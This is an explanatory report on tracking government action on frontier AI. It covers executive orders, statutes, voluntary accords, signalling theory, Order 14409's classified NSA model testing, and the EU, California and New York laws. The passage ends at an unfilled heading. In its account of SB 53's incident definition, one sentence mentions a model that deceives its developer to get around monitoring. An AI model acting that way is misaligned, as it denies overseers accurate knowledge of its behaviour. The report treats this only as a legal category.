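# Tracking and evaluating government action on frontier AI: executive orders, statutes and regulations as signals

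## Background: the kinds of government action and what they can tell an observer

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that develop them. Governments act on it when legislatures pass laws, agencies write rules, presidents give orders to agencies, or officials sign voluntary agreements with companies. Such actions can add duties or remove them. Researchers, companies and journalists follow these actions to judge how a government treats frontier AI now and what it is likely to do next. News reports may describe both a law with fines and a promise that nobody can enforce as "new AI rules", so an observer has to know which kind of action a report describes and how far that action has progressed.

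### The instruments

The instruments differ first of all in binding force: whether anyone can legally compel compliance, and from whom.

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It can bind companies, individuals and the government, and it lasts until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. In the United States, federal law can also displace a state statute, which is called preemption. One example of a statute is California's SB 53 of September 2025, which requires developers of large models to disclose their safety protocols.

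In American usage, a regulation is a binding rule that an agency issues under a statute. It can bind companies only as far as the statute allows. The agency can replace it with a new rule, the legislature can override it, and a court can annul it. According to the chronology in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Chinese regulators issued rules of this kind in March 2025 that require clear labels on AI-generated content. In the European Union, by contrast, a regulation is itself a law that applies directly in all member states. The EU AI Act is one example.

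An executive order is a written command from the US president to federal agencies. Richards (2021) explained in *Executive Orders*, a guide for members of Congress, that an order has the force of law only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. Orders usually affect private parties indirectly, through the agencies' actions. In an AI-related order of June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump told agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

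An executive order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, but the next president can revoke it with a new order without consulting anyone. Richards traced one case through four presidencies. In 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered most federal contractors to post a notice that workers need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked that order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked the younger Bush's order in January 2009. Congress can cancel an order that rests on power it delegated to the president, or refuse to fund it. It seldom cancels one, since a president who likes the order can veto the repeal. According to one study that Richards cited, Congress has modified less than 4 per cent of orders. Congress can also write an order's terms into a statute, as it did with sanctions on Russia, and a president then cannot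 end them with a new order alone.

A presidential memorandum works much like an executive order, and a later president can withdraw it just as easily. Justice Department lawyers concluded in 2000 that a presidential directive's legal effect depends on its substance, not its title. The memorandum ranks one step lower here because it is easier to miss. An executive order with general legal effect must appear in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette, whereas a memorandum appears there only if the president decides that it has such an effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers an AI example, National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 of June 5, 2026, in which Trump told national security agencies to work with industry to give their staff broad access to the most advanced models.

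An agency issues guidance to explain how it reads the law or how others should carry it out. Guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, directs other agencies. Guidance to companies usually creates no duty of its own, but a company that ignores it may end up in a dispute with the agency over the underlying law. The issuing agency can replace guidance at any time. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, listed in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) a March 2024 OMB memorandum on agencies' use of AI that OMB replaced in April 2025.

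A voluntary commitment is a promise by a company to a government that no law compels it to keep. On September 29, 2026, six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that they agreed to control and monitor their models, to have an internal team and an outside auditor check those controls, and to have a board committee oversee the arrangement. The accord adds no regulatory requirements, but Trump told reporters that it was morally binding. A company can stop keeping such a promise without any formal act, and outsiders may not notice for some time.

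Proposals, the last kind of action, include bills, draft rules and draft orders. They come from legislators, agencies or White House staff, bind no one, and lapse when their sponsors drop them or the legislature's term ends. For example, H.R. 6356 is a US bill that would require developers to have certain AI models evaluated before deployment.

This ranking is by legal force, which is a poor guide to practical effect. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet "unbiased AI principles". The order binds only agencies, but any company that wants to sell to the federal government has a reason to comply. Legal force is also no guide to whether a measure tightens or loosens restrictions on AI. Montana's Right to Compute Act of April 2025, for example, is a statute that protects people's right to own and use computing resources against undue government restriction.

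### From announcement to repeal

An action can pass through six stages. Officials announce it, and a legal text appears. Agencies then implement it by doing what the text requires. Authorities enforce it against those who break it, with anything from a request for information to a fine or a court order. Companies change their behaviour. Finally, the action either survives changes of government and policy or is repealed.

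Few actions go through all six in order. A voluntary commitment has no enforcement stage, companies often adapt to a law before it applies, and a government can repeal a measure before anyone implements it. Provisions may also be dropped or changed at each step, as happened with the June 2026 order. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reported that an early draft asked developers to give the government access to certain models up to 90 days before release. In the signed text, the period is up to 30 days before release to "other trusted partners". An observer who treated the draft as policy would have recorded the wrong access period.

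The gap between text and implementation can be just as wide for a very simple command. On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He has called people who don't use the new term "the enemy". More than two months later, some federal agencies were still writing "AI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

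The accord has moved in small steps. In September it had no deadlines. In mid-October, *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the White House task force on AI had formally adopted its charter. On December 3, 2026, the White House published deadlines for the companies. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. Stan also noted that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. From January, outsiders can at least ask whether all six companies have hired an auditor.

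Each kind of evidence observes a different stage.

| Stage | What an observer wants to know | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | What do officials say they want? | Speeches, press statements, drafts, forecasts of what will pass |
| Legal text | Who must do what, and by when? | The texts themselves, counts of them, studies that sort their content into categories |
| Implementation | Did the agencies do it? | Audits, documents that agencies publish |
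| Enforcement | What happens to those who break the rule? | Fines, lawsuits, formal requests for information |
| Company behaviour | Did companies change, and was the rule the reason? | Studies of companies before and after |
| Survival or repeal | Is it still in force? | Records of repeal, delay and replacement |

Much confusion about AI policy comes from treating evidence about one stage of government action as evidence about another. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance* (2026), an entry in a database of digital rules, correctly lists the June 2026 order as "adopted", but that status doesn't show whether any agency met its deadline. Stanford HAI warns that its map of national AI strategies covers what governments have published, so readers should take the data as "policy intent rather than actual progress". In December 2023 GAO made 35 recommendations to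 19 agencies so that they would fully meet existing federal AI requirements. By July 2025 agencies had carried out four, a shortfall that a count of the requirements would not show.

### Signals and momentum

In this report, a signal is a government action that should change an observer's estimate of what the government will later require, enforce or permit. The government need not intend it as a message, so even an unfilled post at a testing agency can be a signal. A law that everyone expected may barely count as a signal on the day it passes, because observers had already factored it into their estimates.

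Signals can be evidence of a government's intent, its capacity to act, or the direction of its rules. Intent is what the people in office want. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president spoke in September 2026 of preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, which was evidence of intent and little else. Capacity includes staff, money, technical skill and legal powers. The task force's charter is a modest sign of capacity. The June 2026 order gave a modest sign of its absence, because it created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities at the Treasury although, as the Congressional Research Service noted, the Treasury had not specifically requested money for one in its 2027 budget. Direction is movement towards tighter or looser rules. Evidence of one of these does not establish the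 others, since a government may want strict rules but lack the staff to apply them, or may build an excellent testing agency and decide to require nothing.

Governance momentum is the change, over a stated period and in a stated direction, in the duties, state capacity and enforcement that apply to frontier AI. Without a direction, "momentum is growing" could describe a wave of new duties or a wave of repeals. In a federal country, the level of government matters too. Stanford HAI reported that US federal policy shifted towards deregulation while state legislatures passed a record number of AI-related bills, so a single figure for American momentum in 2025 would average two opposite movements and show almost no change. Duties and capacity can also change independently. In the June 2026 order, Trump directed agencies to build up their ability to test models, but stated that nothing in the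 section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence.

How much a signal should change an observer's view depends largely on what the government gives up by sending it. A government that plans strict rules and a government that plans none can both declare that they take AI safety seriously. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, an international relations paper, explains the general reasoning. If others know that a person has an incentive to bluff, that person's words cannot credibly reveal their private intentions. A resolved person can still stand out by doing something that an unresolved person would probably find too burdensome.

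Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the point exact. Write R for a resolved government, U for an unresolved one and A for the action:

odds of R after seeing A = odds of R before × P(A given R) ÷ P(A given U)

In an example with invented figures, an observer puts the chance that a government will really regulate at 30 per cent. A government that will regulate would give a speech about AI safety with probability 0.9, and one that won't would do so with probability 0.8, so hearing the speech raises the estimate only to about 33 per cent. For funding and staffing a testing agency, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1, so seeing the government do this raises the estimate to 72 per cent. If it never does, the estimate should fall to 16 per cent. An observer can therefore learn a good deal from the absence of an action when a government that will regulate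 would probably have taken it.

The cost of a signal need not be money. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea of costly signals to AI policy in October 2023 and distinguished four kinds of cost. A government ties its hands when it makes a public commitment, such as a promise to test AI models, and would lose face by backing down. It sinks costs when it incurs them at the start, as with large investments in testing facilities. Instalment costs come later and recur, as with long-running verification of AI systems or accounting for the chips in data centres. Reducible costs come at the start, but the sender can recover them over time, as with spending on more interpretable models.

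By this standard the renaming order is a weak signal. Agencies have to edit some documents, but Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stay as they were. A statute is a stronger signal because its sponsors have to win votes and use up political goodwill to pass it, and repealing it later takes another vote.

The test can be misapplied in two ways. First, the relevant cost is the cost to the government, and a rule that is expensive for companies may cost the ministry that wrote it little, especially if the ministry has no plan to enforce it. Second, the cost shows only the resolve of the government that bore it. A successor that bore none of it may feel free to abandon the policy, which is why an executive order is weaker evidence of policy five years on than a statute is. CSET added that signals can be costly by accident and that observers may misread them,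 so a high cost does not prove that a government meant to send a message.

### Timeline, February 2019 to December 2026

Half of the entries below fall in 2025, and they do not all point the same way.

| Date | Where | Event |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | US | Trump signs Order 13859, which starts the American AI Initiative |
| October 30, 2023 | US | President Joe Biden signs Order 14110, with over 100 requirements for agencies |
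| January 20, 2025 | US | Trump rescinds Order 14110 |
| February 11, 2025 | UK | The government, like the US, declines to sign the Paris summit's declaration on inclusive AI |
| March 14, 2025 | China | Regulators finalise mandatory labels for AI-generated content |
| May 28, 2025 | Japan | Parliament passes the AI Promotion Act |
| August 2, 2025 | EU | The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply |
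| September 29, 2025 | US (California) | Governor Gavin Newsom signs SB 53 |
| January 22, 2026 | South Korea | The AI Basic Act takes effect |
| June 2, 2026 | US | Trump signs Order 14409 on advanced AI and cybersecurity |
| September 29, 2026 | US | Six companies sign the voluntary accord with the White House |
| December 3, 2026 | US | The White House publishes the accord's first deadlines |

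## What an executive order commands, read clause by clause

The US Constitution doesn't mention executive orders. Where Congress has delegated no power to the president, an order has to rest on Article II, which gives the president "the executive power" and the duty to see that officials faithfully carry out the laws. The Supreme Court set a limit on that power in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Harry Truman had ordered his Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike from stopping production during the Korean War. The Court ruled against him because neither an act of Congress nor the Constitution authorized the seizure.

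An executive order binds agencies because their heads work for the president. Company managers don't, so to reach a company, a president has to go through an agency that already has some hold on it. That hold may be a statute that lets the agency demand something, a contract (as with the July 2025 order on the language models that agencies buy), or a grant with conditions attached. An order cannot displace state statutes by itself either, as a law firm client alert on JD Supra pointed out about an earlier AI order. But in an order of December 2025, Trump told agencies to examine how far they could make grants to states depend on the states' AI laws, according to the law firm Miller Johnson.

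An executive order cannot supply money, because Article I lets money leave the Treasury only under an appropriation that Congress has made by law. A president can tell an agency to spend its existing funds differently, within the purposes Congress set, or can ask Congress for more. An agency ordered to build a testing programme without an appropriation for it has to take staff and equipment from other work or build something smaller.

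### Seven questions

Executive orders mix commands with statements of policy and praise for the administration's record. A reader can use seven questions to find the commands and judge how much each one requires.

1. Whom does the president command? A single named official is easier to hold to account than "agencies". Officials who must act "in consultation with" others have to ask for their views but need not follow them.
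2. With which verb? "Shall" creates a duty. "May", "consider" and "as appropriate" leave the decision to the agency. The verb after "shall" matters just as much, because an official who "shall consider" something has done so after one meeting.
3. To produce what? An outsider can look for a directive, a report or a draft rule. It is much harder to look for a priority.
4. By when? Without a date, an agency is never clearly late.
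5. Under which authority? Nearly every order opens with a general appeal to the Constitution and the laws. If the president also cites a statute, it is worth looking up. Ballotpedia's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* reproduces a July 2025 order that cites section 301 of title 3 of the US Code, which sounds weighty but only lets presidents delegate their own functions to officials.
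6. With what money?
7. Subject to which disclaimers? They usually come at the end, and they can take back part of what the earlier clauses seem to give.

### Order 14409 of June 2, 2026

Trump issued Order 14409 as a cybersecurity measure. The White House fact sheet from the day of signing, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), leads with defending government networks, and most of the order's commands concern those networks. The table applies the first four questions to the official text in the Federal Register. CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian federal networks. The NSA is the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems.

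| Who must act | What they must do | Due | What an outsider could look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee on National Security Systems; Secretary of War | Prioritise the cyber defence of national security and military systems | July 2 | Nothing specific |
| Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | Release binding directives and other guidance on civilian systems and defensive tools | July 2 | The directives |
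| Secretary of the Treasury | Form a clearinghouse with industry to find and fix software vulnerabilities | July 2 | A clearinghouse with members |
| OMB director | Determine whether existing grant programmes can pay for AI that detects vulnerabilities | July 2 | A decision, which OMB need not publish |
| Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Expand hiring routes for cybersecurity specialists | August 1 | Vacancies and appointments |
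| Treasury, NSA and CISA | Develop a classified test of AI models and design a voluntary framework for developers | August 1 | The framework's terms, but not the test |
| Attorney General | Prioritise prosecution of people who use AI to break into computers | None | Charges and indictments |

Every row uses "shall", but in the first and last rows the next verb is "prioritize", which an official can satisfy with a memo. Only the last row reaches private parties directly, because it relies on criminal statutes that already bind everyone. Trump added no new crime but singled out people who use AI agents to access data unlawfully. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, advised companies to check what their own agents do on other people's systems. An agent that exceeds its permitted access might expose its owner to liability under the federal computer-crime statute, although the Supreme Court read that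 statute narrowly in 2021.

Section 3 is the most relevant to AI developers. In it, Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until August 1, to deliver two things.

The order calls for a "classified benchmarking process", a secret set of tests of what a model can do in cyber operations, and a threshold that a model must pass to be a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director determines which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian agency that writes technical standards, has a consulting role in building the process, but the order doesn't name it among those the director must consult on the determination.

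The sentence that gives the director this power begins "Such a determination" and follows a clause about determining the threshold. Read strictly, it has the director set the threshold but doesn't specify who decides whether a given model meets it. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), took the director to do both, and objected that if the same office writes and applies the standard, no outside experts are in a position to catch its errors. Liu proposed that research centres working under government contract, such as MITRE's and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, should assess the models, with the agencies still making the final decision. Ropes & Gray pointed out that, because of secrecy, a developer may not know in advance whether a model will meet the threshold, and the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria, though it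 usually does when an agency sets a standard. Foreign governments may also dislike the idea of their developers handing a model to an American intelligence agency.

A designation brings a model under the agencies' other product, the voluntary framework, but puts no duty on the company. Under the framework, developers "would be able to" ask the government whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and help the government select those partners. The partners get the model early so that they can use it to secure critical infrastructure. Liu noted that the order contains no criteria for who qualifies.

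Commentators have misread these lines in several ways. "Up to 30 days" sets a maximum, so a company that grants two days' access is within the terms. The period also ends with release to trusted partners, not to the public. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, a notice for university technology staff, described the draft's review window as running before public release and the signed order as merely shortening it. An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, called such readings mistaken and said the difference matters because the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have a model before anyone else gets it. Even Ropes & Gray, which stressed that the framework is voluntary, referred at one point to a "requirement" to provide access, although the order contains no such requirement.

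The disclaimer that matters most to developers is section 3(c), under which section 3 authorises no mandatory licence. An agency could not cite this order to support turning the framework into a licence. But the clause limits only what section 3 authorises and does not forbid actions based on other powers. It covers licences, preclearance and permits but does not mention reporting duties. It also cannot bind Congress or prevent a later president from signing a different order.

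The order contains little about money, the subject of the sixth question. Agencies must carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations", and Trump told OMB to find out whether any money could be spared from existing grants. The Department of War pays to publish the order, which is the only cost the text assigns to a particular department.

Trump cited only the Constitution and the laws in general as his authority. That is enough to direct agencies, and it fits an order that seeks companies' cooperation but requires nothing of them. Under section 5(c), another standard disclaimer, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so no developer or citizen could have used it to sue if the NSA had missed the August deadline.

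### From the May draft to the signed text

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on May 21 with technology executives present, but he called off the signing hours beforehand. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser and formerly the White House's lead official on AI, and some executives had objected to the text. It also quoted one source as saying that Trump "just hates regulation". Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026).

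Sacks changed his position within the week. He had attended briefings on the order and reportedly indicated that he would not oppose voluntary testing. According to a Politico story summarised by Fortune (2026), he then told Trump that voluntary vetting would work as a licensing regime in practice and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

The draft leaked within about a day, so outsiders could check the text against President Trump's description of the order as a "blocker". Tech Policy Press, an outlet on technology and democracy, replied that companies would not have had to submit anything, and that the strongest provision was 90 days of early access for the government. Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein, writing in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, thought the draft was about as mild as a serious response to the risks could be. They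 were more worried that the White House had no dependable process for settling disagreements over frontier AI.

Twelve days after the cancelled event, Trump signed the order without a ceremony. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) called the signed text "nearly identical" to the leaked draft. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the Washington lobbying firm BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, said that Sacks had won the battle over the delay but lost the war. BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), found two notable differences between the texts. The signed order cut the access period from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. It also required the agencies to consult the Secretary of Commerce through the director of NIST, whereas the draft had them consult the director directly.

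The texts show that the objectors got one number cut by two-thirds, but the secret test, the NSA director's role and the trusted partners all survived. The episode is decent evidence of how far industry pressure could move this White House on a detail, but it does little to show that the White House had given up on testing models. An observer who relied on headlines would instead have recorded a retreat in May and then, from Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), an escape from regulation in June.

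### Two orders for comparison

Joe Biden's Order 14110 of October 2023 shows how a president can use a statute to put a duty on companies. The order directed over twenty agencies, with deadlines of between 30 and 365 days, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order*. Most of it concerned the government's own conduct, but section 4.2(a) invoked the Defense Production Act to reach companies (Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Congress passed that statute in 1950 to steer industry towards military needs, and it includes a power to demand information from companies.

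Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", Biden's term for powerful general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks. A compute threshold determined which models were covered. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the training process, who held the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the finished model), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those clusters too.

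The verbs show the difference between the two presidents' approaches. Biden wrote in Order 14110 that the secretary "shall require" reports. Trump wrote that officials shall "design a voluntary framework" through which developers "would be able to" grant access. Both sentences command officials, but only Biden's leads to a requirement on companies, and it can do so only because it relies on a statute. That requirement is only as strong as the claim that the statute covers the case, which a company can dispute in court. Biden's order was the more demanding of the two, but it was not a licensing regime, because it required information and did not claim a power to stop a release.

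Trump's Order 14434 of September 29, 2026, which replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage, is worded more firmly than either. The executive branch "shall use" the new term and "will not acknowledge" the old one. Yet *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a page on Inside the Suits, a small independent site that tracks official promises, shows that the order gives agencies no deadline for the switch, so an agency whose web page still uses "AI" has not missed one.

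Trump defined "super intelligence" by reference to the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people set. A spam filter plausibly meets that definition, so in federal documents "super intelligence" does not single out the most capable models. The law firm Wiley's alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) added that existing regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording until someone amends them.

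The order's command to propose a federal definition of super intelligence could eventually matter more than the new name. As Dickey explained, the president's science adviser had 60 days, until November 28, to submit legislative language for the definition, with possible changes to existing statutes. A new definition could widen or narrow what those statutes cover, but the order requires only a proposal, which Congress would have to pass. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has predicted that Congress will go on saying "AI" except for the most advanced models.

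The order is also an unusually clear example of the limits of a president's authority. Giella reported that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order telling state agencies to keep the term "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. Both orders can stand because Trump directs federal agencies and Newsom directs California's.

### Whether a voluntary framework stays voluntary

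Sacks's worry about Order 14409 persisted beyond the May draft. After the signing, BGR noted that the industry still feared a voluntary system would become mandatory, and several law firms advised clients to prepare for something like that.

The law firm Ropes & Gray wrote that voluntary frameworks tend to harden into "de facto standards of care" when most of an industry joins them. Courts judge negligence against a standard of care, which is the level of caution they expect of a reasonable company. Suppose five large developers let the NSA test their models and a sixth refuses, and criminals then use the sixth company's model to shut down a hospital. Even though nobody ordered the company to take part, the hospital's lawyers will ask why it alone skipped the test. Insurers and large customers may well ask the same question before anything has gone wrong.

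A later government that wants compulsory testing would also have much less to build once the tests, the threshold and the staff exist. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) described the framework as a possible foundation for stronger federal oversight, and suggested that developers consider whether to allow for the 30 days in their release schedules. A later president would still need a statute to compel anyone, and Order 14110 is a precedent for trying the Defense Production Act, at least to require information.

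Jones Walker, another law firm, saw the opposite weakness. The framework has many of the outward parts of oversight, including a test, an authority that designates models and a period of access, but no power to block a release. If the NSA's testers find something alarming on day 29, the developer can still release the model on day 31. Jones Walker took the cut from 90 days to 30 as confirmation, arguing that the White House would not have given up two-thirds of the window so readily if it had thought the window mattered for safety. That inference goes a little far, because if testers need only three weeks, 30 days is enough. But the text supports the main point, since no clause in section 3 lets an official delay a release.

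The two camps are partly answering different questions. Ropes & Gray asked whether a company can realistically stay out, and Jones Walker asked whether the government can stop a company that has joined. Every company could end up submitting to testing while the testers still have no power to block anything. According to the analysis in Just Security, which falls between the two, the government gains a means of controlling the market indefinitely if the industry signs up, but the arrangement depends on companies' willing cooperation, which raises the question of what they get in return. They do get a say in choosing the trusted partners, which could matter a good deal to a company with favoured customers.

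These analyses make the hardening argument plausible but don't prove it. Ropes & Gray's example is a certification scheme for companies that sell AI to the state of California. The firm acknowledged that the scheme applies only to state vendors, and the chance to win a contract is a stronger incentive than anything in Order 14409. The secrecy of the NSA's threshold also weakens the argument. A court would find it awkward to fault a company for failing a standard that neither the jury nor the company's own engineers may read. It could much more easily fault a company for never having offered its model for testing. So if the framework does harden, participation is the part most likely to become expected. Early signs would include questions in insurance policies or federal contracts about whether a developer took part, and a lawsuit that cites a refusal as evidence of negligence. If a developer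 openly declined and lost no customers, contracts or insurance coverage over it, that would be evidence against hardening.

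## What statutes and regulations require, and of whom

Trump could only invite developers to join the testing scheme in Executive Order 14409. Through SB 53, however, California's legislature could require large developers to publish a safety framework and let the state's attorney general sue those that don't. Most AI companies will never have any duties under SB 53 because they fall outside its definitions, so the definitions in an AI law deserve as much attention as the duties.

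The table lists, for six laws, the regulated party, the trigger that brings a model or company under the law, the duty, the exemptions, the start date and the maximum penalty. These entries cover most of what a frontier AI law does. "Operations" are the arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model.

| Law | Regulated party | Trigger | Main duties | Exemptions | Start | Maximum penalty |
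|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based | A general-purpose model; more duties above 10^25 operations or after designation | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content; for the top tier also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Research before release; partial exemption for open-source models below the top tier | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
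| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Over 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | Strict conflict with a federal contract | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with models in New York | As in California | Much as in California, but incident reports within 72 hours and a filed disclosure statement | Academic research at accredited colleges; the Empire AI consortium | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation |
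| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Companies that develop AI or offer it in products and services | Generative AI; "high-impact" uses; 10^26 operations plus further criteria for safety duties | Notices to users, labels, risk management | National defence and security | January 22, 2026 | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act | Public bodies, researchers, companies | None | Cooperation with government policy | None needed | In full from September 1, 2025 | None |
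| China, interim measures on generative AI | Providers of services to the public in mainland China | A public service; a security review if it can sway public opinion | Lawful training data, control of content, labels | Research and internal use | August 15, 2023 | Penalties in other statutes, or suspension of the service |

### The EU's two tiers

Under the EU AI Act, a provider is a company or other body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The Act applies even if the provider gives the model away or is based outside the EU.

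The Act defines a general-purpose model loosely, as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) added a threshold that companies can check. A model probably qualifies if its developer used more than 10^23 operations to train it and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This test is only indicative. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech doesn't qualify, even if it was trained with 10^24 operations, because it has a single use. The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

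Providers of general-purpose models have four main duties, listed on the European Commission's *Article 53* page. They must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and give documentation to companies that build products on the model. They must also adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers that release a model's weights and architecture under an open-source licence are exempt from only the first two duties.

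The upper tier covers models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes with the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, providers of these models must also test them adversarially, assess and reduce risks at EU level, and report to the AI Office. The open-source exemption doesn't apply to these models.

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks later. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The EU has postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand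 enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine rises with a provider's worldwide turnover. It is €600 million for a provider with €20 billion in turnover, and €15 million, or 30 per cent of turnover, for one with €50 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and the Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, which could cost the provider more than any fine.

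### California and New York

California's SB 53 classifies AI developers by training compute and revenue. It defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, according to the enacted text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The act took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

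Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A small developer's transparency report needs little more than the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer's report must also summarize its risk assessments and their results. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

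Under SB 53, a company writes its own framework of safety thresholds and safeguards. The law sets no level of danger above which the company may not release a model. If the company fails to follow its framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold. The company can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

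In both California and New York, the duties cover more developers than the civil penalty for failing to publish or report, which applies only to large frontier developers. A start-up that trained a model above 10^26 operations and concealed an incident would break the law but face no fine under that clause. A tracker that recorded only that incident reporting is mandatory would omit this difference.

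The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without hurting anyone, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. A low number of reports would therefore be weak evidence that little had gone wrong.

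New York's RAISE Act shows why an observer should check for amendments. The governor signed the bill on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The December text covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, and set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the amendment as bringing the act closer to California's law.

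The current text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs in some ways from California's law. New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, while California gives them 15 days from discovery. New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement identifying their main owners, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the state's costs of administering the act. California protects employees who report dangers and lets them sue over retaliation, but the RAISE Act has no equivalent.

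New York also gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write rules. The office may consider further reporting requirements, so New York's requirements could grow without another vote in the legislature. California's Office of Emergency Services can adopt regulations that accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's, but SB 53 gives it no comparable power to add duties.

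### South Korea, Japan and China

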